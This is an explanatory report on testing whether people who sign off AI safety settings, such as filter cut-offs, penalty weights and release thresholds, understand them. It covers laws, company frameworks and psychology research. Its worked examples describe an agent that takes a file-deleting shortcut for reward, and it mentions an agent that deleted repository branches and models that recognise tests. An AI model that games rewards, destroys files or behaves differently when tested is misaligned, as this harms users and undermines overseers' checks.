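# Checking That People Who Approve AI Safety Settings Understand Them

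## What a safety setting does and what it means to understand one

Companies that build or run AI systems choose numbers that set how cautious those systems are, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, or how high a new model may score on a test of dangerous abilities before the company holds back its release. Someone approves each number, but that person may not know what it will do. People often agree to things they haven't understood. Users of Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes programs and runs commands on a person's computer, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and when a research vendor replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. These figures don't transfer to someone approving a release,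 who has more time and far fewer prompts, but they do show that approval alone is weak evidence of understanding.

A *safety setting* is a number or option, chosen by people, that determines how cautious an AI system or its release process is. A *risk threshold* is a safety setting that specifies the level of measured risk, capability or suspicion at which a stated action follows, such as blocking a request or halting a release. Developers train many systems by rewarding some outcomes and subtracting reward for others, and a *penalty weight* sets how much reward the system loses for each unit of unwanted behaviour. The *approver* is the person whose sign-off puts a safety setting into force. A *comprehension check* is any procedure that requires the approver to show that they understand the setting instead of only saying that they do.

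The person who approves a safety setting is usually not the engineer who worked it out. *Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people justify the claim that a system is safe, distinguishes the domain expert who builds the justification from the decision maker who must judge whether the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Approvers are decision makers in this sense. They also differ from people who watch an AI system's outputs one at a time, because a threshold applies to every later case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that stepping in takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They worry most about people who have responsibility without control, but an approver who can veto a setting and can't tell what it does has control and lacks understanding.

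### A misuse filter

A hypothetical company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter gives each request a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a cut-off, called the risk threshold. At the current threshold, the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Both figures sound good. But 1% of 999,900 harmless requests is 9,999 false alarms a day, against 90 correct ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

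90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The filter is working properly, but harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. Now suppose the company raises the cut-off, so that a request has to look more suspicious before the filter flags it. The filter then catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Per day | Current cut-off | Higher cut-off |
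|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The higher cut-off reduces alarms by roughly nine tenths and lets three times as many harmful requests through. An engineer could fairly call it "stricter" because it requires more evidence before an alarm, but an approver who hears that word may think the company is becoming more careful about misuse when it is becoming less careful. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm, such as a user being blocked or a human reviewer spending ten minutes on it, and on how much harm a missed request could do. Reasonable people could choose either cut-off, but they need to understand this trade-off to choose sensibly.

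The rarity in the example is realistic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company compares detecting these messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

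Developers often decide what rate of false alarms they can tolerate, then set the cut-off to match. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a model for screening conversations, used the lowest cut-off that flagged no more than 5% of safe items in its test set. At that cut-off, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests. If the same two rates held for the invented chatbot, there would be 49,995 false alarms a day and only about one alarm in 640 would be right, so "at most 5%" could mean something different to the person who signs than to the person who ran the test. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek came within 0.3 percentage points on F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful items caught, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. An approver who saw only the F1 scores would have thought the two filters were nearly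 equal.

False alarms can also fall for reasons other than a moved cut-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter, told to err towards blocking, followed by a slower one that reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged. Adding the slower stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, while missed dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. The trade-off runs in the same direction as in the invented example, though the figures for misses come from only 52 real cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. It later cut those diversions by about 85% by rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, which can in principle reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. Anthropic gave no figure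 for misses, saying only that the new filter would "generally" still trigger on dangerous content. An approver offered "85% fewer false alarms" needs to ask what change produced the reduction and how it affected the misses.

### A penalty for deleting files

The second invented example concerns training. An agent earns a reward of 10 for finishing a task and nothing for failing. It can use a safe method that works 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 6. Or it can take a shortcut that always works but deletes somebody's file, for which it loses λ, the penalty weight. The shortcut is therefore worth 10 − λ, and an agent that has learned to get the most reward takes it whenever

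10 − λ > 6, that is, whenever λ < 4.

Suppose λ is 1 and, after complaints about lost files, a team proposes raising it to 3. Tripling the penalty lowers the value of the shortcut from 9 to 7, which is still more than 6, so the agent deletes as many files as before. Raising λ from 3 to 5 would stop the deletions, and raising it from 5 to 50 would have no further effect.

The point at which behaviour switches also depends on things that have no place in the setting itself. If the monitoring software detects only half of the deletions, the agent loses λ only half the time, the shortcut is worth 10 − λ/2, and the switch point moves to 8. If the reward for finishing the task goes up to 100, the safe method is worth 60, the shortcut 100 − λ, and (with every deletion detected) the switch point is 40. In general, for a task reward R, a safe method that succeeds with probability p, and a probability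 d of detecting a deletion,

switch point = R(1 − p) / d

So a colleague who raises the task reward for reasons unrelated to safety can undo a penalty that an approver signed off the month before, even though λ stays the same.

Real training is messier than this, and an agent may never discover the shortcut. But such deletions do happen. Anthropic lists among its own incidents an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. The lesson about penalties also holds well beyond toy cases. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) write in *Position* that a penalty weight "has no meaning on its own", because it only fixes how much one quantity counts against others that may come in different units. They add that its effects are often nonlinear and that a value that works for one task may fail on another.

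Their simplest demonstration has the same jump as the file-deleting agent. The problem is to make cos(x) as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin(x) equals ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. This curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at one end. The answer is π/2 for any c below 1, which ignores the limit, and 0 for any c above 1, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. No value of c gives the right answer. The researchers also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. A finer search might have found a weight that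 hit 70%, as they concede, but nobody could have worked out that weight from the requirement alone.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend a stated limit for non-negotiable requirements. For the invented agent, that could be "delete a file in no more than 1 task in 100". The agent would then do best by taking the shortcut once in 100 tasks and using the safe method otherwise, for an average reward of 6.04. If the task reward rises to 100, the limit is still 1 in 100. Anyone can check whether the agent meets the limit, and loosening it is visible. Lowering a penalty weight, Ramirez and colleagues point out, can look like routine tuning.

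Approvers still need to understand a setting when it is a limit. If the monitor detects only half the deletions, a limit of 1 recorded deletion in 100 tasks allows 2 real ones. An agent that stays within the limit in training may also exceed it in use, and training under a limit can be harder to carry out. A penalty may be better for behavior a developer only wants to discourage. Fixed penalties are also common, so approvers will keep encountering them.

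### Recall, inference and prediction

*Recall questions* test whether an approver can repeat a fact about a setting, *inference questions* test whether they can apply it to a case, and *prediction questions* test whether they can say what would happen if the setting changed.

| | Misuse filter | Deletion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of harmful requests does the filter catch? (90%) | What does the agent lose for a detected deletion? (1) |
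| Inference | An alarm has gone off. How likely is it that the request is harmful? (Under 1%) | Which method does the agent use now? (The shortcut) |
| Prediction | If we raise the cut-off, how many more harmful requests will get through each day? (20) | If we raise the penalty to 3, how far will deletions fall? (Not at all) |

A person can get the top row right and the rest wrong. For example, someone who remembers "90%" may say that an alarm is 90% likely to be right, which is off by a factor of about 100. Prediction matters most for the approver's job, because approving a setting means preferring it to another, which requires predicting what each would do.

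The philosopher Catherine Elgin takes a similar view. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) quotes her definition of understanding as something that "enables nontrivial inference, argument, and perhaps action" on its subject. Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise, rather than recite the figures. They do not ask an approver to know everything, only what the decision depends on. The approver of the misuse filter needs to know how many harmless requests it flags, but not how the software computes a suspicion score.

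Whether a question tests recall or prediction depends on what the person has already heard. If the briefing note includes the sentence "misses will rise from 10 to 30", then a question about misses at the higher cut-off tests recall. A prediction question needs a change whose effect nobody has worked out for the approver. For example, what happens to the share of correct alarms if harmful requests rise tenfold, to 1,000 a day, and the cut-off stays where it is? (It rises from 0.9% to about 8%, because there are now 900 correct alarms against 9,990 false ones.) Another question could be whether a penalty of 6 is enough if the monitor turns out to miss half the deletions. (It isn't, because the switch point is 8.)

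### Feeling sure and being right

The easiest way to find out whether approvers understand a setting is to ask them. This measures *self-rated understanding*, which is how well people say they understand. *Tested understanding* is how well they answer questions with known answers. One reason the two can differ is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe one can explain how something works until one has to do it.

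One small experiment comes close to the penalty example. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They recruited 11 people who had studied, researched or worked with reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which rewards and penalties shape behaviour. Participants first took a quiz on the rules of a game and played it. In the game, an agent has to find food and water in a tiny grid world. Participants then saw pairs of reward functions, the formulas that set what the agent gains and loses. For each pair, they were asked to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of the agent's possible behaviour. The researchers had trained agents on each formula, so they knew which choice led to better results.

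When participants saw only the formulas, they picked the better one 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The participants had relevant training and had just gone over the rules of the game. One wrote that it was "very hard" to look at a reward function and guess what would happen. Six participants took longer with the formulas alone than with help and still made worse choices. When the researchers added a score for how well each formula agreed with the expert's ranking, the average rose to 93%.

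The study also measured people's sense of understanding separately from their success, by asking which version of the task had most improved their grasp of the reward functions. The two measures agreed: people did better with the added score, and 91% named a version that included it. The study is evidence, from a very small group and a toy problem, that people who know the field can read a reward formula and fail to foresee its effect, but it doesn't show that they misjudge their own understanding. An approver with less training would probably not find the task easier, though nobody in this study was approving anything.

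### Why most of the evidence comes from outside AI

There are almost no direct tests of approvers. Barrett and colleagues wrote questions for decision makers covering each of their five abilities, but had not yet tried them on anyone, so it is not known whether the questions can be used to distinguish people who understand from people who don't. Laws place duties on approvers, but a duty to understand doesn't prove that approvers do.

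Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer. Patients sign consent forms, and researchers have asked them afterward what they thought they were agreeing to. Other researchers have run trials of quizzes and of *teach-back*, which means asking people to explain in their own words what they were told, correcting errors, and asking again. Psychologists have studied how sure people feel before and after they try to explain something. Experiments in which people read technical rules or risk figures and then answer questions about them are closer to the two examples, because the mental work is nearly the same whether the subject is a medical test or a misuse filter. Records of accidents and of systems in use show what people did with real settings when the consequences were real, which laboratory studies can't show.

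None of these people is in quite the same position as an approver. A patient usually makes the decision once, without training, and bears the result. An approver may have years of experience and a staff to ask, but may also be under pressure to ship, and the risks fall mostly on others. Expertise should make approvers' errors rarer than patients', while pressure and distance from the harm could make them more common. The net effect has not been measured well. The medical evidence is therefore more useful for choosing how to check understanding than for estimating how many approvers would fail, and it cannot establish what the pass mark should be.

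## What laws and company safety frameworks ask of approvers

A company can inform an approver by sending the relevant figures, train them with a course, and argue that they are competent because they have a degree or ten years in the job. None of these shows whether the approver understands a particular setting. The approver of the misuse filter could have all three and still misread the word "stricter", and only a duty to demonstrate understanding would reveal the mistake. Medical consent law leaves a similar gap between disclosure and understanding. The main rules for AI include many provisions on information, some on training and competence, and almost none on demonstrating understanding.

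### The EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. This legal category includes software that screens job applicants or scores credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 14 covers the people who oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it so that overseers are "enabled" to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system.

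A provider can "enable" somebody to understand a system by writing a good manual, even if that person never reads it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. This duty is more closely tied to the individual, but a deployer could probably satisfy it with a job description and a training record. Practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise say that oversight depends on the overseer's literacy, training and authority. A person can meet all these conditions for understanding and still misread a threshold.

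Neither article is really aimed at approvers. For example, the person who sets a hiring tool's cutoff score for rejecting applicants may never watch the tool at work. Article 9, on risk management, is more relevant because it requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment or what they must know.

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028.

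Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and has applied since February 2025. It covers staff who operate or use any AI system, high-risk or not, which would arguably include an executive who approves a filter's cut-off. The 2024 text told providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that these people had sufficient AI literacy for their work, but it did not require an exam. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists AI literacy among the subjects that the Omnibus changed, so employers can no longer rely on the 2024 wording to know their obligations. The Commission's opening proposal, in November 2025, was to have public authorities encourage literacy instead of obliging companies to ensure it. Even the 2024 text required only general AI literacy, which someone could have without knowing what a particular cut-off does.

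### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025 and the Omnibus did not postpone. The Act requires them to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of society-wide harm. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show they comply. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns approvers.

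Under that chapter, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It defines tiers of risk, at least partly by what its models can do, justifies them, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can question the company's reasoning but doesn't supply the numbers. This arrangement is reasonable in that the company knows most about its own models, but it limits the code's safeguard to how well the company understands its criteria.

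The chapter is more specific about who is responsible for the result. A company that signs must give oversight of systemic risk to its board or another suitably independent body, make executives and operational teams responsible for managing the risk, and have somebody check that the process works. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions. An investigator could therefore find out who was responsible for a bad threshold and what information they had received. But the chapter provides no way to check beforehand whether a responsible director could say what would happen if the threshold changed.

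GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules and for state laws in California and New York. If these voluntary frameworks omit something, the laws can easily omit it too.

### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report with the colleagues' comments and any from outsiders. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do about its models as a result. The officer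 also decides how to interpret the policy where that takes judgment, so the same person can interpret a threshold and help decide whether a model has crossed it.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, normally receive the report and the decision after the two executives have approved it. They must approve the decision themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This exception adds approvers for what may be the hardest kind of argument to assess, but the policy doesn't require them to show that they understand it.

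Many people can object to a report, but apart from the marginal-risk exception, the policy gives none of them a formal veto over it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like, and can send it to someone other than the officer. The trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Also, no one has to check what the two approvers understood. An outside reviewer checks whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. About once a year, another outsider reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company could pass both reviews even if the chief executive had misread the central table of a risk report.

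### What "double" means

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows how much an approver may have to understand. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and the doubling plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research.

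A footnote explains the arithmetic. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power behind the best models grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that the "effective scale" grows 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years into one, and two ordinary years give 9 × 9 = 81. An approver who took "double" to mean 2 × 9 = 18 would be a long way off, because 18-fold growth is only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate:

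log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3

If staff reported 40-fold growth, this approver would think the company had passed the threshold some time ago, but the actual rate would be about 1.7 times the ordinary one. Here the mistake leads to too much caution, but confusing the rate of progress with researchers' productivity could lead to too much caution or too little. According to the footnote, the two differ because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out.

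The baseline is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. For example, human researchers might be running out of easy ideas, so that effective scale would grow only threefold this year without AI but grows ninefold with AI tools. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth is the same as threefold growth twice over. But if effective scale also grew ninefold a year in the best earlier period, progress is no faster than it was then, and the threshold is not met.

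Anthropic settled that kind of case only in version 3.4, where it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already reworded the passage in April, after readers noticed that the February text could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, according to its change history (Anthropic, 2026). An approver who had studied the February version carefully might therefore have given a wrong answer in August. A check of understanding can become outdated when the company revises the rule.

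An approver also has to know what happens once a model passes the threshold. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In version 3.4, passing the research threshold triggers a list of company plans, such as keeping comprehensive logs of internal AI development, and requires an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic must delay only in certain situations involving competitors, such as when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An approver who remembers the 2023 policy may mistakenly expect the same commitment to pause.

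### What the approvers have to read

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* runs to 186 pages and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The post tries to explain one of them, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report builds its case on misalignment from eight main claims, most of them graded in words such as "low" and "unlikely".

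The third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments about training make it "somewhat unlikely". An approver has to judge whether these grades add up to "very unlikely". That depends on how far the four arguments could fail together, which the grades don't show.

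Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and suppose each argument reaches its figure on its own, starting from even odds. If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

(20/80) × (35/65) × (35/65) × (20/80) ≈ 0.018

This is a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four arguments rest on much the same evidence, such as good behaviour in tests that the models recognised as tests, the last three add little to the first, and the probability could stay near 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Two approvers could read the same words, agree with all four arguments, and not realise that their estimates of the probability differ tenfold.

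A report can also be wrong, and then understanding it doesn't help much. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the company's report, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company revised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. An approver who knew all the filters' settings would still have been wrong about what the filters covered.

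### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates expertise from authority more openly. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, and employees can raise concerns about breaches of the framework. But the person who decides may have relied on the group's summary, and the framework does not provide for anyone to test whether that person could reconstruct the group's reasoning.

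One of that version's "Critical" thresholds concerns AI that improves AI. A company meets it by producing a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, completed in four weeks, which implies an ordinary time of about 20 weeks. An approver applying this threshold would have to know how large an improvement counts as a generation and how many months count as several. OpenAI measures weeks per generation and sets its threshold at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic measures growth per year and sets its threshold at a doubling. A director who moved from one company to the other and kept the first company's idea of "dramatic" acceleration could be wrong by a wide margin.

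Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, leaves more to the approver's judgment. Its comparable threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because developers have used AI to speed it up. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", and the approver has to decide which years to use as the historical baseline. Before a general release of a model that has reached such a threshold, the company's "appropriate governance function" has to review a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. This function is a body or a role rather than a single named signatory, and the framework gives less detail than Anthropic's on how employees can object. It doesn't include a test of the reviewers' understanding either. A vague threshold makes such a test harder to write because the company has to agree on the answers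 beforehand. Trying to write one might be useful simply because it would push the company to reach that agreement.

### Outsiders who examine the grounds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed the reasons behind several of Anthropic's judgments. In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A year earlier Anthropic had shared more, including drafts, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

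Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but for different reasons. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

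For an approver, the reasons for a rating matter as much as the rating. Suppose one executive signs "low" because they believe the safeguards are strong, and another because they believe the models aren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. Both would give the same answer to a recall question ("What is the rating?"). A prediction question can reveal the difference, such as what would happen to the rating if the next model were much more capable and the safeguards stayed the same. The first executive might expect little change, while the second would want a new assessment before release. METR's review lets outsiders see that this question was worth asking Anthropic's approvers, but not how the approvers would have answered.

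METR examined the automated-research threshold more closely. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with better access, the evidence was hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the public can't test the reasoning.

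On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An approver who missed the words "or expect" in the policy would probably have thought one of the statements was a mistake.

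Anthropic then brought more outsiders close to these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive reports that evaluators with employee-like access have begun work there. He also proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of AI development. The same essay announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Embedded evaluators could, in principle, sit in on an approval and question the approver. But they usually examine the evidence about the models, so someone would have to add the approver to their brief.

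### Should the rules prescribe a method?

There are good reasons for a law not to specify how a company should check understanding. The AI Act covers credit scoring and medical devices as well as chatbots, and no single quiz would suit them all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists and experiments for Article 14. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments with real overseers are informative but expensive, and their results may not apply in other contexts. A regulator short of time would probably choose the checklist, and companies would then train people to pass it, so that they could answer even prediction questions from memory.

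Anthropic's experience with testing its models supports the same conclusion. In 2024 it gave up prespecified evaluations, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. Questions for approvers might become outdated just as quickly, given that the company has revised the meaning of one threshold twice since February 2026. Barrett and colleagues' questions are also untried, so a law requiring them would rest on a guess that they work.

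So far, leaving the method open has mostly meant having none. Anthropic's policy is precise on other matters, since it sets the number of employees who must see an unredacted report and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. It could also require each approver to answer questions about a threshold before signing, and let staff choose the questions. Without some such requirement, the annual review of procedures has nothing to check on this point. Approvers also have reasons not to volunteer. A senior executive may not enjoy being quizzed by a junior colleague, and a written record of wrong answers could be damaging in court after an accident.

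These objections mostly concern different things, so a rule could accommodate both. It could require that a check take place before an approval, that somebody other than the approver choose the questions, and that the company keep the answers, while leaving open whether the check is a quiz, an interview or a worked example. Proposals for comprehension audits and personal statements of understanding partly do this. A company could still abuse the rule by asking only easy questions, but an outsider could read the questions and see that they were easy, which a signature alone doesn't allow.

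## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

Approvers who say they understand a setting may be sincere but wrong, because people judge their own understanding largely by a fallible feeling. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as an ability, which people show by correctly working out what would happen if things were different. The feeling of understanding is only a fallible sign of that ability, but it's still useful because people use it to judge when they know enough to stop looking. An approver who reads a risk report until it feels clear is relying on this feeling, and if it comes too early, they may never get to the missed requests.

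### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the experiments that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. After each explanation they rated their original knowledge again. They then answered a diagnostic question that experts consider central to understanding the device, and gave another rating. Last, they read a short expert explanation and rated themselves once more.

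Ratings dropped sharply along the way, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. They had judged their knowledge of facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films) much more accurately. This contrast is the main reason to think the illusion differs from ordinary overconfidence. People know what a complete recipe looks like, so they can tell whether they have one, but a causal explanation has no obvious end. An executive who is rightly sure about the approval procedure (who drafts the report, who comments, who signs) could therefore be wrong to feel just as sure about what the threshold does.

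Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, repeated the core of the method in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Five trained judges also scored the written explanations on the same seven-point scale, which gives a rough measure of what participants could explain. The first study, whose participants were almost all students, covered either devices or procedures, and the other two covered only devices.

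| Participants and topic | Before explaining | After explaining | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, devices, made to feel powerful | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| Study 1, devices, made to feel powerless | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| Study 1, procedures, made to feel powerful | 4.43 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Study 1, procedures, made to feel powerless | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Study 2, devices | 3.38 | 3.13 | about 3.5 |
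| Study 3, devices | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 |

Self-ratings for devices fell in every study after participants tried to explain them, but the fall didn't always bring the ratings closer to the judges' scores. In the third study, participants first rated themselves 1.30 points above the judges' scores, and explaining lowered their ratings by 0.40, less than a third of the gap. In the second, the judges scored participants slightly higher than they had first scored themselves, so explaining moved their ratings further from the judges'. Incentives may account for some of this difference, since the second study offered vouchers for the best performance and the third gave them out regardless of what people wrote. In either case, an approver's revised self-rating would be a poor substitute for having somebody read the explanation.

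The researchers also tested whether power affects the illusion, which matters here because approvers are usually senior. They made students feel powerful by having them imagine choosing a flatmate or interviewing job applicants, and in the third study they measured how powerful people generally felt. Power had a very small and unreliable effect on the illusion, although in the first study it made people overrate their knowledge of procedures compared with the judges' ratings. Imagining a flatmate interview is very different from running a company, so this is weak evidence about executives, but it gives no particular reason to think that they are worse than their staff at judging whether they can explain a mechanism.

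Part of the fall in ratings doesn't come from explaining the thing being rated. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people recruited online to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell even for the devices they hadn't explained. In a second experiment, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much as the others'. A third experiment mixed devices with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China, and the pattern held across these topics, so that failing to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood snow.

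So an approver who struggles to explain the misuse filter might also become less sure about the deletion penalty, whatever they know about penalties. The extra doubt could be useful, but someone would still have to compare the approver's answers with the correct ones to find out which setting they had misunderstood. The doubt may not last either. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that a second session of explaining could reduce the illusion again, and by more than the first, which could happen only if some of the illusion had survived or returned.

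### Why knowing the parts feels like enough

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes. When people have a device in front of them, they can see much of how it works, and they may mistake what is visible in the device for their own knowledge. They also confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car and can name the brake lines and pads may feel that they have explained braking, even if they can't say how one part acts on the next. People also seldom have to give a full explanation, so they rarely find out that they can't.

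*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives a related account, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked how a device works, they consider whether they could operate it. A person trying to pair a phone with a speaker, for example, may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

The approver of the misuse filter is in much the same position. They may have a dashboard that shows the suspicion score, the cut-off and the number of alarms, and be able to define each term. They know that raising the cut-off reduces alarms, which is enough to operate the filter. But to see why fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, they have to combine the error rate with the rarity of harmful requests, and the dashboard's labels don't show how. Similarly, someone who can define the easy words "reward", "penalty"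 and "detection" may still not see that raising the reward can undo the penalty.

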